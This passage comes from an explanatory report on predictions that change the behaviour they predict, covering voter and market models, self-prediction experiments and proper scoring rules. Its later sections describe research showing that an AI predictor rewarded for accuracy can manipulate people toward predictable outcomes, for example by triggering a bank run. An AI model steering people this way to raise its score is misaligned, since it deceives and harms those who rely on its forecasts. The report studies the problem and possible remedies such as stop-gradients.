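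*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* also argues that Simon misapplied Brouwer's theorem, and that the burden of his proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. The second claim seems fair if it means that the important assumption is about people. No theorem can establish that voters react smoothly to polls, and the mathematics is short once we assume they do.

### Markets, and forecasts that people only half believe

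A market may have no correct public forecast even if none of its traders is contrary. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Economies without a correct forecast must break one of the conditions under which Brouwer's theorem guarantees one. A forecaster who relies on Simon's result therefore has to check those conditions for his own market, and can't infer that they hold because its traders are well behaved.

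Palacio-Vera points out about Grunberg and Modigliani's model that the correct forecast, even where one exists, depends on how far people believe the forecaster. Suppose only half of the voters in the election who might react believe the pollster. The candidate's share is then the average of 0.54 and 0.62 − 0.2P, which is 0.58 − 0.1P, and the correct forecast is about 52.7%. If the pollster assumes that everyone believes him, he publishes 51.7% and she wins 52.8%. He can't be sure from his record how far people will believe him next time, since each success or failure may change their trust in him.

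Palacio-Vera tries to do without this knowledge by modelling people who revise their expectations after each wrong guess about what others will do. If enough of them are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect from others, and people correct only part of each error, their behaviour settles at a level that depends on their incentives, not on anyone's forecast. A forecaster who predicts that level will eventually be right, whether or not people believe the forecast. If everyone is a hermit and corrects the whole error each time, behaviour swings back and forth forever, for the same reason that correction failed with f(p) = 1 − p.

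When everyone is a "tracker", someone who does what he expects others to do, a public forecast comes true only if people fully believe it. Palacio-Vera gives the example of a forecaster who publicly predicts that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half of whatever he announces. Seven sixteenths cooperate, as he privately predicted, so his public forecast is false.

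The learning model is more relevant to daily traffic than to elections. Drivers choose a route every morning, so their behaviour has time to settle, provided that conditions don't change faster than they learn. A particular election happens only once, so a forecast of it can be wrong even if voters would have settled into the predicted behaviour after several more elections.

### Bob and the prediction machine

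The philosopher Amanda Askell's essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives an example of Scriven's jump in one person's behaviour. Researchers have a machine that predicts people's next acts with 99% accuracy, so long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, doesn't do an act if he sees that the machine gives it a probability of 50% or more, and does it if he sees a probability below 50%. The researchers ask the machine to predict what Bob will do after he sees its answer.

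No probability the machine announces to Bob is right. f(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the graph jumps over the diagonal without meeting it. The machine's smallest possible error is 50 percentage points, which it makes by announcing 50%, because Bob then never does the act. Announcing a probability therefore works no better with Bob than announcing an act. Askell concludes that we can't always predict such an agent even with full information about him, but that this may not be very worrying, since it happens where the prediction itself affects what he does.

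Now suppose that Bob's resistance fades in gradually. He always does the act if the announcement is 0.45 or lower and never if it is 0.55 or higher, and in between the chance falls in a straight line:

f(p) = 5.5 − 10p.

At p = 0.5 this gives 0.5, so the machine has a true announcement. But the announcement has to be very precise. An error of 0.01 shifts Bob's behaviour by 0.1, so if the machine announces 0.51, he does the act only 40% of the time. Announcing the resulting probability each time doesn't correct the error, since 0.51 leads to 0.4, then to 1, then to 0, then back to 1. Repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 finds 0.5 at once, but only because the ramp happens to be centred there. In general, the predictor would have to know the ramp's position to within a fraction of a percentage point.

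Bob could react this way without a complicated temperament. Suppose he keeps his original rule but reads the announcement from a needle on a dial, with a random error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. If the needle points to 0.48, he reads a number below 0.5 with probability 0.7, which is also the value of 5.5 − 10 × 0.48. These errors turn the jump into exactly this ramp. If the machine printed "48%" in large type, he would read it without error, and there would no longer be a fixed point.

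A predictor facing the original Bob can also randomise. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers an event whose probability is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is right. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it, the average forecast equals the frequency of the event. With Bob, the machine would toss a coin to choose between announcing 49.9% and 50%. Bob would always act after the first and never after the second, so he would act about half the time, which is close to the average announcement.

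Perdomo also shows how a forecaster can find such forecasts without already knowing the reaction function, a question that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani left open. One algorithm weights its errors on earlier forecasts by how close those forecasts were to the number it is considering, then picks a number at which the weighted errors cancel out. The average error over n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth. This holds even if an opponent hears every forecast before choosing the outcome. Against Bob, the algorithm's forecasts would end up hovering around 50%.

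This success is real but limited, because Perdomo's result for jumps covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. A researcher who tallies the "49.9%" and "50%" forecasts separately will find that Bob always does the act after the first and never after the second. Both forecasts are badly wrong every time, and they look right only because their errors cancel.

### Can a finite machine react gradually?

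Whether Bob has a fixed point depends on whether his reaction truly jumps or only changes very steeply. *Fixed points and free will*, an essay prompted by the economist Bryan Caplan's argument for free will, suggests that physics excludes true jumps. A real transistor's resistance, for example, changes continuously with the voltage, though textbooks may treat the transistor as an on-off switch. The essay also describes a hypothetical quantum computer that receives the announced probabilities as a quantum state. A small change in that state changes the probability of each output only slightly, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point.

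A commenter objects that a probability such as 0.5 has infinitely many digits, so a finite machine has to act after reading only some of them. Suppose a machine reads only the first binary digit after the point, and does the act if it is 0 and refuses if it is 1. One half can be written in binary as 0.1000... or as 0.0111..., with the ones going on forever. The machine refuses if it is given the first form and acts if it is given the second, although both are the same number.

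This machine is continuous in one sense, because it always reacts the same way to two digit strings that agree for long enough. But the space of digit strings is full of gaps, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't hold there. The commenter notes that permuting the digits can give a continuous function with no fixed point. The essay's author agrees that the argument fails for an ideal finite automaton, but replies that no such thing exists. Real agents measure with some error, and if a little noise is added to a continuous reaction, there is still an announcement that is almost right with high probability.

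Another commenter points out that a modern flash memory cell may hold only about 400 electrons, so its charge comes in whole units. The author answers that the probabilities of what the electrons do can still vary continuously, which is all the argument requires.

Each side seems right about a different kind of announcement. If the predictor must choose one of 101 cards, from "0%" to "100%", Bob can react differently to each card, so it does not matter whether his circuits are continuous. The counting argument for votes still shows that some card is roughly right if neighbouring cards get similar reactions, but Bob reacts in opposite ways to "49%" and "50%". If the announcement is a voltage or the position of a needle on a dial, a fixed point probably exists, but a sharp enough switch can make it useless in practice. With a ramp from 0.4999 to 0.5001, an error of one ten-thousandth turns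 a 50% chance into certainty.

### What a true 50% is worth

Suppose the predictor finds a fixed point at 50% and announces it. One commenter on the essay argues that he then has no predictive power, because a fair coin would guess the agent's next act just as well. The essay's author replies that the announcement still predicts that the agent will do each act about half the time. Someone who says "50%" out of ignorance can get that frequency badly wrong. The author's example is an agent who picks the second of two acts if the predictor gives the first a chance of 75% or more, and otherwise always picks the first. If a predictor keeps telling her "50%", she will pick the first act every time.

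A true forecast of 50% gives some information about the long run, but almost none about what the agent will do next. Other fixed points allow better predictions, depending on how the predictor uses them. The same commenter imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the fixed point is 70/30 and the predictor rolls a ten-sided die so that he guesses the likelier act 70% of the time. If his die and her choice are independent, they match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If he guessed the likelier act every time, he would be right 70% of the time.

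| Fixed point for the likelier act | Right if he guesses at random with those odds | Right if he always guesses the likelier act |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

These guesses have to be sealed, since an agent who hears a guess may react to it as well as to the announced probability.

Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can be very uninformative. In the example with the small jump at 0.5, the randomised forecasts pass every test that treats similar forecasts alike, yet they explain none of the variation in the outcome, because the forecaster says nearly the same thing whether or not the event is about to happen. Their average squared error is about 0.25, which is as bad as any forecast can do in that example. If the forecaster always announced 0, the event would happen 1% of the time. That forecast isn't a fixed point, but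 its average squared error is only 0.01, and people would learn much more from it about what will happen.

Announcing the fixed point also makes Bob harder to predict. The machine is right about him 99% of the time as long as he doesn't see its prediction. Once he reads a true "50%" off the dial, his act depends on a tiny error in his eyesight, and a machine that can't predict that error will be right only half the time. The loss is smaller for agents who react less strongly to the forecast. In the reversion model, a candidate with a 90% chance of winning without an announcement had a true public forecast of about 78%, so someone who always bets on such candidates would win 78% of the time after the announcement instead of 90%.

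## How people react when their behaviour is predicted

To find a true announcement, a predictor needs to know the agent's reaction function. The reaction functions of the walkers and guests described so far were invented, but experiments give some idea of how real people react. An agent reacts with *compliance* if hearing that she will do something makes her more likely to do it than if she had heard no prediction, with *defiance* if it makes her less likely to do it, and with *indifference* if it makes no difference.

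### Asking people to predict themselves

In most of the experiments, people predict their own behaviour, probably because a researcher can get such a prediction just by asking. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) describes an early experiment by the psychologist Sherman (1980). Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When they were later asked to do it, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction.

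The group predicted a rate of 49%, which was 45 percentage points above the 4% rate among people who weren't asked to predict. But making the predictions changed what people did, and the group's actual rate was 31%, so its predictions were only 18 points too high. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". Predicting erased three fifths of the error here, but 49% was still not a fixed point for the group, because predicting it did not lead to a rate of 49%.

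Greenwald and colleagues tested whether asking people to predict if they would vote affected turnout. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, they telephoned 60 Ohio State University students who said they were registered at the campus precinct. The callers checked that each student knew where and when to vote, then asked a randomly chosen 32 whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and the callers asked them for their most important reason. Official records showed that 26 of the 32 (81%) voted at the campus precinct, compared with 16 of the other 28 (57%). The gap stays between 23 and 25 percentage points however one counts the four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere.

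That gap amounts to about eight students. It is statistically significant at the 5% level, but Greenwald and colleagues admit that it is not significant after a standard correction for small samples. Their other experiment, on 62 students who had not registered to vote, found no clear effect. Of the students asked to predict, 69% said they would register before the deadline. Even on the most generous count, only 41% did, compared with 33% of the students who made no prediction.

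Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting experiment with a larger group that was more representative of the American electorate. According to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, interviewers telephoned voters in a New England town in the two days before the presidential primary of March 2000. They drew cards to decide whether to ask each voter for a prediction, a reason to vote, both or neither. The 1984 callers had asked for both together, so nobody could tell which had worked. In 2000 neither request had a significant effect on turnout, alone or combined. The result was the same for people who had voted often, sometimes or rarely in the past.

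The second result doesn't prove that the first was a fluke, because a primary is less prominent than a presidential election, and Greenwald and colleagues had suspected that the method works best for acts people feel they ought to do. But eight students are weak evidence, and the larger, better-designed experiment should count for more.

### How large is the question-behaviour effect?

Psychologists now use the term *question-behaviour effect* for any change in behaviour caused by asking people about that behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of the effect, with about 55,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of this size would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to roughly 61%.

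The true figure is probably lower. The sample contained too many small studies with large effects, as would happen if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.15, or about 57% in the same example. The effect was larger in students (0.31) than in other people (0.12), and in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17).

Questions that asked for a prediction had an average effect of 0.29, and questions about intentions had an average effect of 0.12, although this difference could be due to chance. For risky or undesirable acts, the average was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. A predictor therefore can't assume that people comply equally with every kind of prediction, even predictions they make about themselves.

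Researchers disagree about why predicting one's own behaviour can change it. UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016) reports on a review by Spangenberg and colleagues, which covered 104 studies with more than 2 million participants and found consistent changes in behaviour. They attribute these changes to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's own standards. Someone who has said she will vote can avoid this discomfort by voting, or by persuading herself that voting doesn't matter much. Wood and colleagues tested this explanation by rating how uncomfortable participants in each study would feel if they failed to do as they had predicted. The change in behaviour was no larger in studies with higher ratings.

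In their commentary *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared the review by Wood and colleagues with their own more sceptical review, and called the case for using such questions in public health "currently limited". Later evidence has mostly supported them. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 53%. In six of these trials, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The average effect in those six was −0.02, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

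The registered trials don't quite settle whether self-prediction works, because most of them used questionnaires about attitudes, intentions or habits. One trial of 39,538 people added questions about bowel-cancer screening to a letter sent before the invitation. Asking people how they feel about screening may well have less effect than having them say "yes, I'll go".

The newest meta-analysis is more favourable but much smaller. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025) covers only patients and people making decisions about their health care. Across 13 comparisons from seven articles, those who answered questions were 1.17 times as likely to show the outcome, such as coming for a vaccination. If 50 people in every hundred would otherwise have come, that ratio means about 58 would come after answering questions. But the results varied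 more than chance would explain, and one of the studies combined its questionnaire with a motivational exercise. It is therefore hard to prefer this estimate to the near-zero result from the registered trials, which had about 59,000 participants.

None of these studies shows a person's full reaction function, because they asked people to predict their own behaviour instead of giving them a prediction. People usually choose the answer that reflects well on them. The 32 students in 1984 all predicted that they would vote. We therefore have some evidence of what people do after saying "I'll vote", but none of what those students would have done if a caller had told them "You won't."

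### A contest with a brain-reading machine

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) gave ten people a reason to prove a prediction wrong and measured how late they could still do so. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the same group, describes the experiment as a "duel" between a person and a computer. Each participant faced a button on the floor and a light on a screen. Participants won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light had turned red.

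Electrodes on her scalp recorded her brain activity, and a sensor on her calf recorded when the muscle began to move her foot. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers used the recordings from this stage to train a program to detect the *readiness potential*, a slow electrical signal that can start more than a second before a voluntary movement. In the next two stages, the program turned the light red whenever it detected that she was about to move. The red light therefore worked as an announcement that she was about to press the button, and she lost a point if she then pressed it.

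Participants pressed the button on green in about two thirds of trials when the light changed at random, but in only about a third when the program controlled it. If the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, they hardly ever moved. If it came later, they couldn't help starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button.

When a participant didn't move after a red light, she might have cancelled a movement, or the program might have raised a false alarm. To help tell these apart, the program left the light green in 40% of the trials in these stages and only recorded when it predicted a movement, so the participant didn't see the prediction. Many of these hidden predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement, whereas red lights that early were almost never followed by one. The natural explanation is that participants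 saw the early red lights and cancelled. This isn't conclusive, because trials with hidden predictions continued until the participant pressed the button, so a false alarm would also have looked like an early prediction. But a second brain signal that accompanies preparation for movement was present in the unclear trials and absent when the light had turned red at random, so at least some of the unclear trials were probably real cancellations.

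Other experiments give similar times for this *point of no return*. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett of 0.13 seconds before the act. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* lists a figure for each of 12 people. The mean is 0.25 seconds and the median 0.20, but the individual figures range from 0.08 to 0.67. A warning 0.4 seconds before the act would have come in time for all but one of them.

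After the point of no return, the prediction "Your foot will start to move" comes true whatever the participant wants, but "You will press the button" can still turn out false. When a prediction is made minutes or days ahead, people have ample time to change course, so the outcome depends on whether they want to. We can't learn this from the duel, because participants lost a point if they didn't stop.

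### Being told what someone else expects

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the term *reactance* for the unpleasant feeling people have when something threatens their freedom. The feeling drives them to win that freedom back by acting against the threat. A prediction of someone's choice leaves all her options open, but she may still feel that it removes some, because taking the predicted option can now look as if she never had a choice.

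Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, describe an early experiment by Hannah and colleagues (1975). Participants took a personality test and then made a series of choices between two card designs. Partway through, the researchers told them that the test had predicted their remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. Those told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those told it was low. This looks like defiance, but the predictions weren't genuine, and participants received the same pay whatever they chose.

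Gorny and colleagues used real predictions and real money in a *dictator game*, in which one player receives a sum and decides how much to send to another, who has no say. They trained a program on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict, from details such as age and sex, whether a person would send 0–25%, 25–50% or 50–100% of the sum. Some participants saw the prediction about them before deciding, and others played without one.

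Seeing the prediction did not significantly affect whether people chose an amount outside the predicted range, but those who saw it tended to send less within the range. The announcement could change behaviour without becoming less accurate because the ranges were wide. Someone who would have sent $4 out of $10 could hear "25–50%", send $3 instead and still confirm the prediction. A predictor who can't find an exact announcement that will come true may therefore find a vaguer one that will.

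People also differed in ways the average didn't show. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about reactance did leave the predicted range significantly, by sending less. Defiance could explain this, but sending less also left them with more money, so some may have used the prediction as an excuse to do so. A person who hears "0–25%" can defy the prediction only by sending more, which costs her money.

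In a third version of the experiment, an earlier participant decided whether the player would see the prediction. Giving fell most among players from whom this person withheld it. These players never saw the prediction, so they can't have been defying its content. Keeping a prediction quiet may therefore still change people's behaviour if they learn that someone has withheld it from them.

Unseen predictions had a large effect in another set of experiments, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026). Participants played a low-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, in which they could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 only if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B. Participants knew this rule but not the prediction, and they knew that their choice could not change what was in Box B. Taking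 both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the dollar and took only B, compared with 26 of 100 who believed that a random wheel had decided B's contents. In the second, with 601 participants, 42–45% took only B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed the process was random. Human predictions also had this effect. When 303 other people read stories with a similar structure, 37% gave up the sure gain after a human expert's prediction, 27% after an AI's and 11% with no prediction. No AI had actually predicted anyone's choice in these studies.

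Naito and Shirado suggest that these people treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If the AI is right with probability a, then by this reasoning taking B alone is worth 3a dollars on average and taking both boxes is worth 1 + 3(1 − a), so B alone is better only if a is above 2/3. Participants' average estimate of a was about 62%, and those who took only B did not trust the AI significantly more than those who took both. Some of those who took only B must have trusted it more than the average, but this reasoning doesn't seem to explain everyone who gave up the dollar.

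In a final study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The prediction was always "B alone" for one group and always "both" for the other. Overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. The improvement came from the group predicted to take both boxes, where anyone who took only B found it empty and so had a good reason to switch. By the fifth round, 69% of this group took both boxes. But in the second study, 85% of the people who believed in a random process took both boxes without any practice. Compared with that baseline, telling people about the AI made "both" a less accurate prediction, and five rounds of experience only partly reversed this effect, so the prediction was not self-fulfilling by the definition used in this report.

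### From an average to one person

Across these studies, the average reaction to a prediction is usually small, and its direction depends on the act and on who makes the prediction. A small average could mean that nearly everyone is indifferent, or that compliance and defiance nearly cancel out. Suppose an experimenter tells half the walkers in a large crowd that they will turn left, and the other half that they will turn right. Here are two crowds that would give him the same results:

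| | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 40% | 0% |
| Always right | 40% | 0% |
| Do as told | 20% | 60% |
| Do the opposite | 0% | 40% |
| **Share turning left after "left"** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Share turning left after "right"** | **40%** | **40%** |

In both crowds, hearing "left" instead of "right" raises the share who turn left by 20 points. Every walker in the first crowd has a fixed point, but two in five in the second have none. The experimenter can't tell the crowds apart, no matter how many people he tests, because each walker hears only one of the two announcements.

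The same applies to the 1984 voting experiment, in which 81% of the students voted after predicting that they would, compared with 57% of those who made no prediction. Leaving chance aside, asking for a prediction may have led 24 in every hundred students to vote and deterred nobody, or it may have led 43 to vote and deterred 19 who would otherwise have voted. The turnout figures fit both possibilities, and the second seems unlikely only because of what we generally know about people.

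Someone forecasting a whole group's behaviour doesn't need to know which is right. A pollster who publishes an expected vote share needs only the average reaction to each figure he might publish. The man at the fork is talking to one walker, and he can't tell from an average over other people which row of the table she is in. Knowing her reactance score would help, but he would still be relying on an average, taken over people like her instead of everybody.

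An experimenter has to test a person many times to learn how that person reacts. This works for pressing a button, because one press is much like the next, and it allowed researchers to estimate a separate point of no return for each of 12 people. Even so, the Berlin group expects this point to shift from trial to trial, and doubts that anyone can tell on a given trial whether it has passed. Repetition causes a further problem with choices that people think about. Participants who played against the AI changed their behaviour over five rounds, so the later rounds tested people who had learned from the earlier ones.

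Suppose the walker doesn't change in this way, and over hundreds of walks she turns left 60% of the time after hearing "left" and 40% of the time after hearing "right". The table then applies to her too, with occasions in place of people. She might ignore the prediction on most days and follow it on the rest, or she might follow it on three days out of five and do the opposite on the other two. To announce a probability, the man needs only the frequencies, which he can find by running the same kind of test with probabilities. But to tell her which way she will turn today, he has to know whether today she would ignore the prediction, follow it or do the opposite.

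## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will announce

A forecaster may earn money or a reputation by being accurate, and developers train forecasting programs to maximise an accuracy score. Such rewards often lead a predictor away from a fixed point, because a predictor that knows the agent's reaction function can score higher by making her easier to predict than by telling her the truth.

### Scores with and without an audience

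A *scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecast points once we know the outcome. The *quadratic score* is minus the squared error. Let y be 1 if the walker turns left and 0 if she turns right. A predictor that announces a probability p of turning left scores −(p − y)². If it announces 70%, it loses 0.09 points when she turns left and 0.49 when she turns right.

Suppose first that she never hears the forecast, and that the predictor believes she will turn left with probability q. Its expected score is

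−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for error. The second is a penalty for how unpredictable she is, which is largest (0.25) when q is one half and zero when her act is certain. The predictor can't change q, so it does best by announcing p = q, which removes the error. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, as here, reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the highest expected score. The *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, is also strictly proper, and developers use it to train language models.

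Now let her hear the forecast. Her probability of turning left becomes f(p), and the expected score becomes

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The announcement now affects both penalties. Take a suggestible walker with f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, whose only fixed point is 50%.

| Announcement | Chance that she turns left | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
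| 0% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.0004 | 0.2176 | −0.218 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.0016 | 0.1204 | −0.122 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | −0.05 |

The true announcement gets the worst score. A predictor that maximises its score will announce a 100% chance that the walker will go left, while privately predicting 95%. The walker, who would have had an even chance of going left or right, then nearly always goes left. The predictor could equally announce 0%, which gets the same score, and she would nearly always go right.

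*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) explains this by comparing the predictor to a trader in a betting market. Suppose a trader owns 100 contracts that each pay $1 if the walker turns left, and there is a 60% chance that she will. Another contract costs 62 cents, and buying it would raise that chance to 61%. He would lose a cent on the new contract, but each of the 100 he already owns would gain a cent in value. He therefore keeps buying, and the price he is willing to pay no longer shows what he believes.

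### How far the best-scoring report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues studied this problem for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. Some researchers hope oracles would be safer than other advanced AI because they wouldn't pursue goals in the world, but an oracle that earns points by steering people would be pursuing such a goal.

They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule, and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is p* but for which some other announcement scores better. The proof starts with an agent who does exactly as she is told, so that f(p) = p and every announcement is true. Any strictly proper rule gives some of these true announcements a higher expected score than p*. (The quadratic score gives more to the more confident ones.) Now make her slightly less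 obedient:

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

For any α above 0, p* is the only fixed point. But if α is small enough, the announcement that earns a higher reward is still almost true, and the predictor loses less reward from the slight error than it gains. The suggestible walker is the case where p* = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

Such cases are common. If f is smooth and the best announcement under the quadratic score is neither 0% nor 100%, it satisfies

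p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. The left side is the amount by which the predictor overstates its belief. It is zero only if p is exactly one half or the slope is zero there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a smooth reaction function drawn at random, under mild conditions, the chance of such a coincidence is zero.

The direction of the error depends on the slope. The predictor overstates the probability of the likelier act if the agent tends to follow forecasts, and understates it if she tends to resist them. For example, the walker with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p has a fixed point at 60%, but the best-scoring announcement is 57.5%, after which she turns left 61.25% of the time. The lower figure makes her more likely to turn left and so easier to predict, but it improves the score only slightly, from −0.24 to −0.2388.

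How strongly the walker reacts to the announcement limits the size of the error. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the best announcement differs from the probability it produces by at most L/2 under the quadratic score and by about 0.22L under the logarithmic score. Predictors can reach these limits for slopes up to one half. For example, f(p) = 0.625 + 0.25p has a fixed point at about 83%, but the quadratic score is highest if the predictor announces 100%. The walker then turns left 87.5% of the time, so the forecast is 12.5 percentage points too high.

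When the agent reacts more strongly to the forecast, the forecast may be nearly accurate but far from the fixed point. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the only fixed point is 80%, and f has a slope of 0.97 below it and is flat above it. Announcing 80% scores −0.16. But an agent who hears "0%" does the act only 2.4% of the time, so that announcement scores better, at −0.024. The forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, but it has almost eliminated an act that she would have done 80% of the time after hearing "80%". Checking the predictor's accuracy would therefore not reveal that it was steering her behaviour.

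Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, where the outcomes' probabilities were a randomly chosen linear function of the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced. By the same measure, certainty of one outcome is about 1.41 away from certainty of another. People may not react to forecasts in the way random linear functions do, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

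### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

When the person has only two possible acts, a different strictly proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, under which the penalty for a given misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kq) as the true probability q rises. The best-scoring announcement is then wrong by at most L/K, and we can choose K to be as large as we need.

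But the stakes become extremely uneven. For the suggestible walker, L is 0.9, so guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point takes K = 90. The same misreport is then penalized about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A program that learned from such scores might be much worse at forecasting near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They also prove that, with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given limit on its slope.

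### Matching the report to the belief

Another approach keeps the scoring rule but changes how the predictor chooses its report. The predictor finds the report that would score best given its current belief about the walker, ignoring the report's effect on her. It then works out what she would do if she heard that report, updates its belief, and repeats.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as placing a *stop-gradient* in front of the belief. The gradient is the rate at which the expected score changes as the announcement rises. For the quadratic score it is

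2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

The first term moves the announcement towards the belief, and the second is the reward for steering. A stop-gradient removes the second term. When the predictor announces 90% to the suggestible walker, the first term is −0.08 and the second is +0.72, so a predictor that uses both raises its announcement towards 100%, while one with a stop-gradient lowers it towards the fixed point.

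Ordinary training can leave out the second term without anyone planning it. A program makes a forecast p, observes whether y is 0 or 1, and adjusts p to reduce (p − y)², treating y as given. On average, this adjustment includes only the first term.

Let S(p, q) denote the expected score of announcing p when the true probability is q. An announcement p is *performatively optimal* if it maximises S(p, f(p)), which accounts for the announcement's effect on the probability. An announcement p* is *performatively stable* if p = p* maximises S(p, f(p*)), with the probability held fixed at f(p*). Under a strictly proper rule, only p = f(p*) maximises that score, so p* is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

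Whether the optimal point or the stable point is better depends on what the score measures. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning research, people who deploy models usually want the optimal point but settle for a stable one because it is easier to find and certify. Preferring the optimal point makes sense if the score measures something they care about, such as losses on loans. If we want a true forecast, we should prefer the stable point even though it scores worse.

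A predictor that corrects the whole error each time is using the step-by-step correction described earlier. Its predictions converge to a unique fixed point from any starting point if the absolute value of the slope never exceeds some fixed number below 1. If this holds only near a fixed point, the predictor has to start close enough to it. Convergence can be slow, as with the suggestible walker, where each correction removes only a tenth of the distance to 50%. A predictor that starts at 90% then needs 36 corrections to get within one percentage point. Smaller corrections sometimes work better than full ones. With f(p) = 1 − p, full corrections starting from 0.9 never settle, but correcting half the error moves the prediction to 0.5 in one step.

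### Which fixed point it reaches

A stop-gradient doesn't ensure that the predictor ends up at a good fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be true. If the AI starts at 55% and corrects itself repeatedly, it ends at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it ends at 90%, and the bank probably fails because of where the AI happened to start. An AI that maximised the quadratic score would do worse still. It would announce 100%, and a run would follow about 95% of the time.

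Treutlein and Hudson consider the stop-gradient safer because the predictor reports what it believes and doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They think it would be safer still to ask only about things the predictor can't influence. The predictor's developers may undo the stop-gradient by accident if they try many learning programs and keep whichever earns the highest total score. This selection will favour programs that steer people, even if no single program takes its own influence into account.

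How a predictor learns therefore matters as much as how we score it. *Predictors as Agents* argued that a system trained only to predict would output whichever fixed point it scores best on, but it now opens with a retraction for this reason. Suppose a program gives prediction A 70% of the time and prediction B 30% of the time, and each comes true when given. Its training data are then 70% A and 30% B, so training does not shift it towards B, even if B is easier to predict in detail. The author still expects simpler fixed points to get more weight, because they are easier for learning programs to represent.

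One could also take the choice away from the predictor. Heitzig proposes an oracle that answers with a set of values instead of a single number, and proves that a self-consistent set always exists. One version treats all fixed points equally, which stops the oracle from choosing the start-up founder's future for her, but an answer that allows both 0.1 and 0.9 won't do much to help her decide whether to go ahead.

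### Making predictors compete

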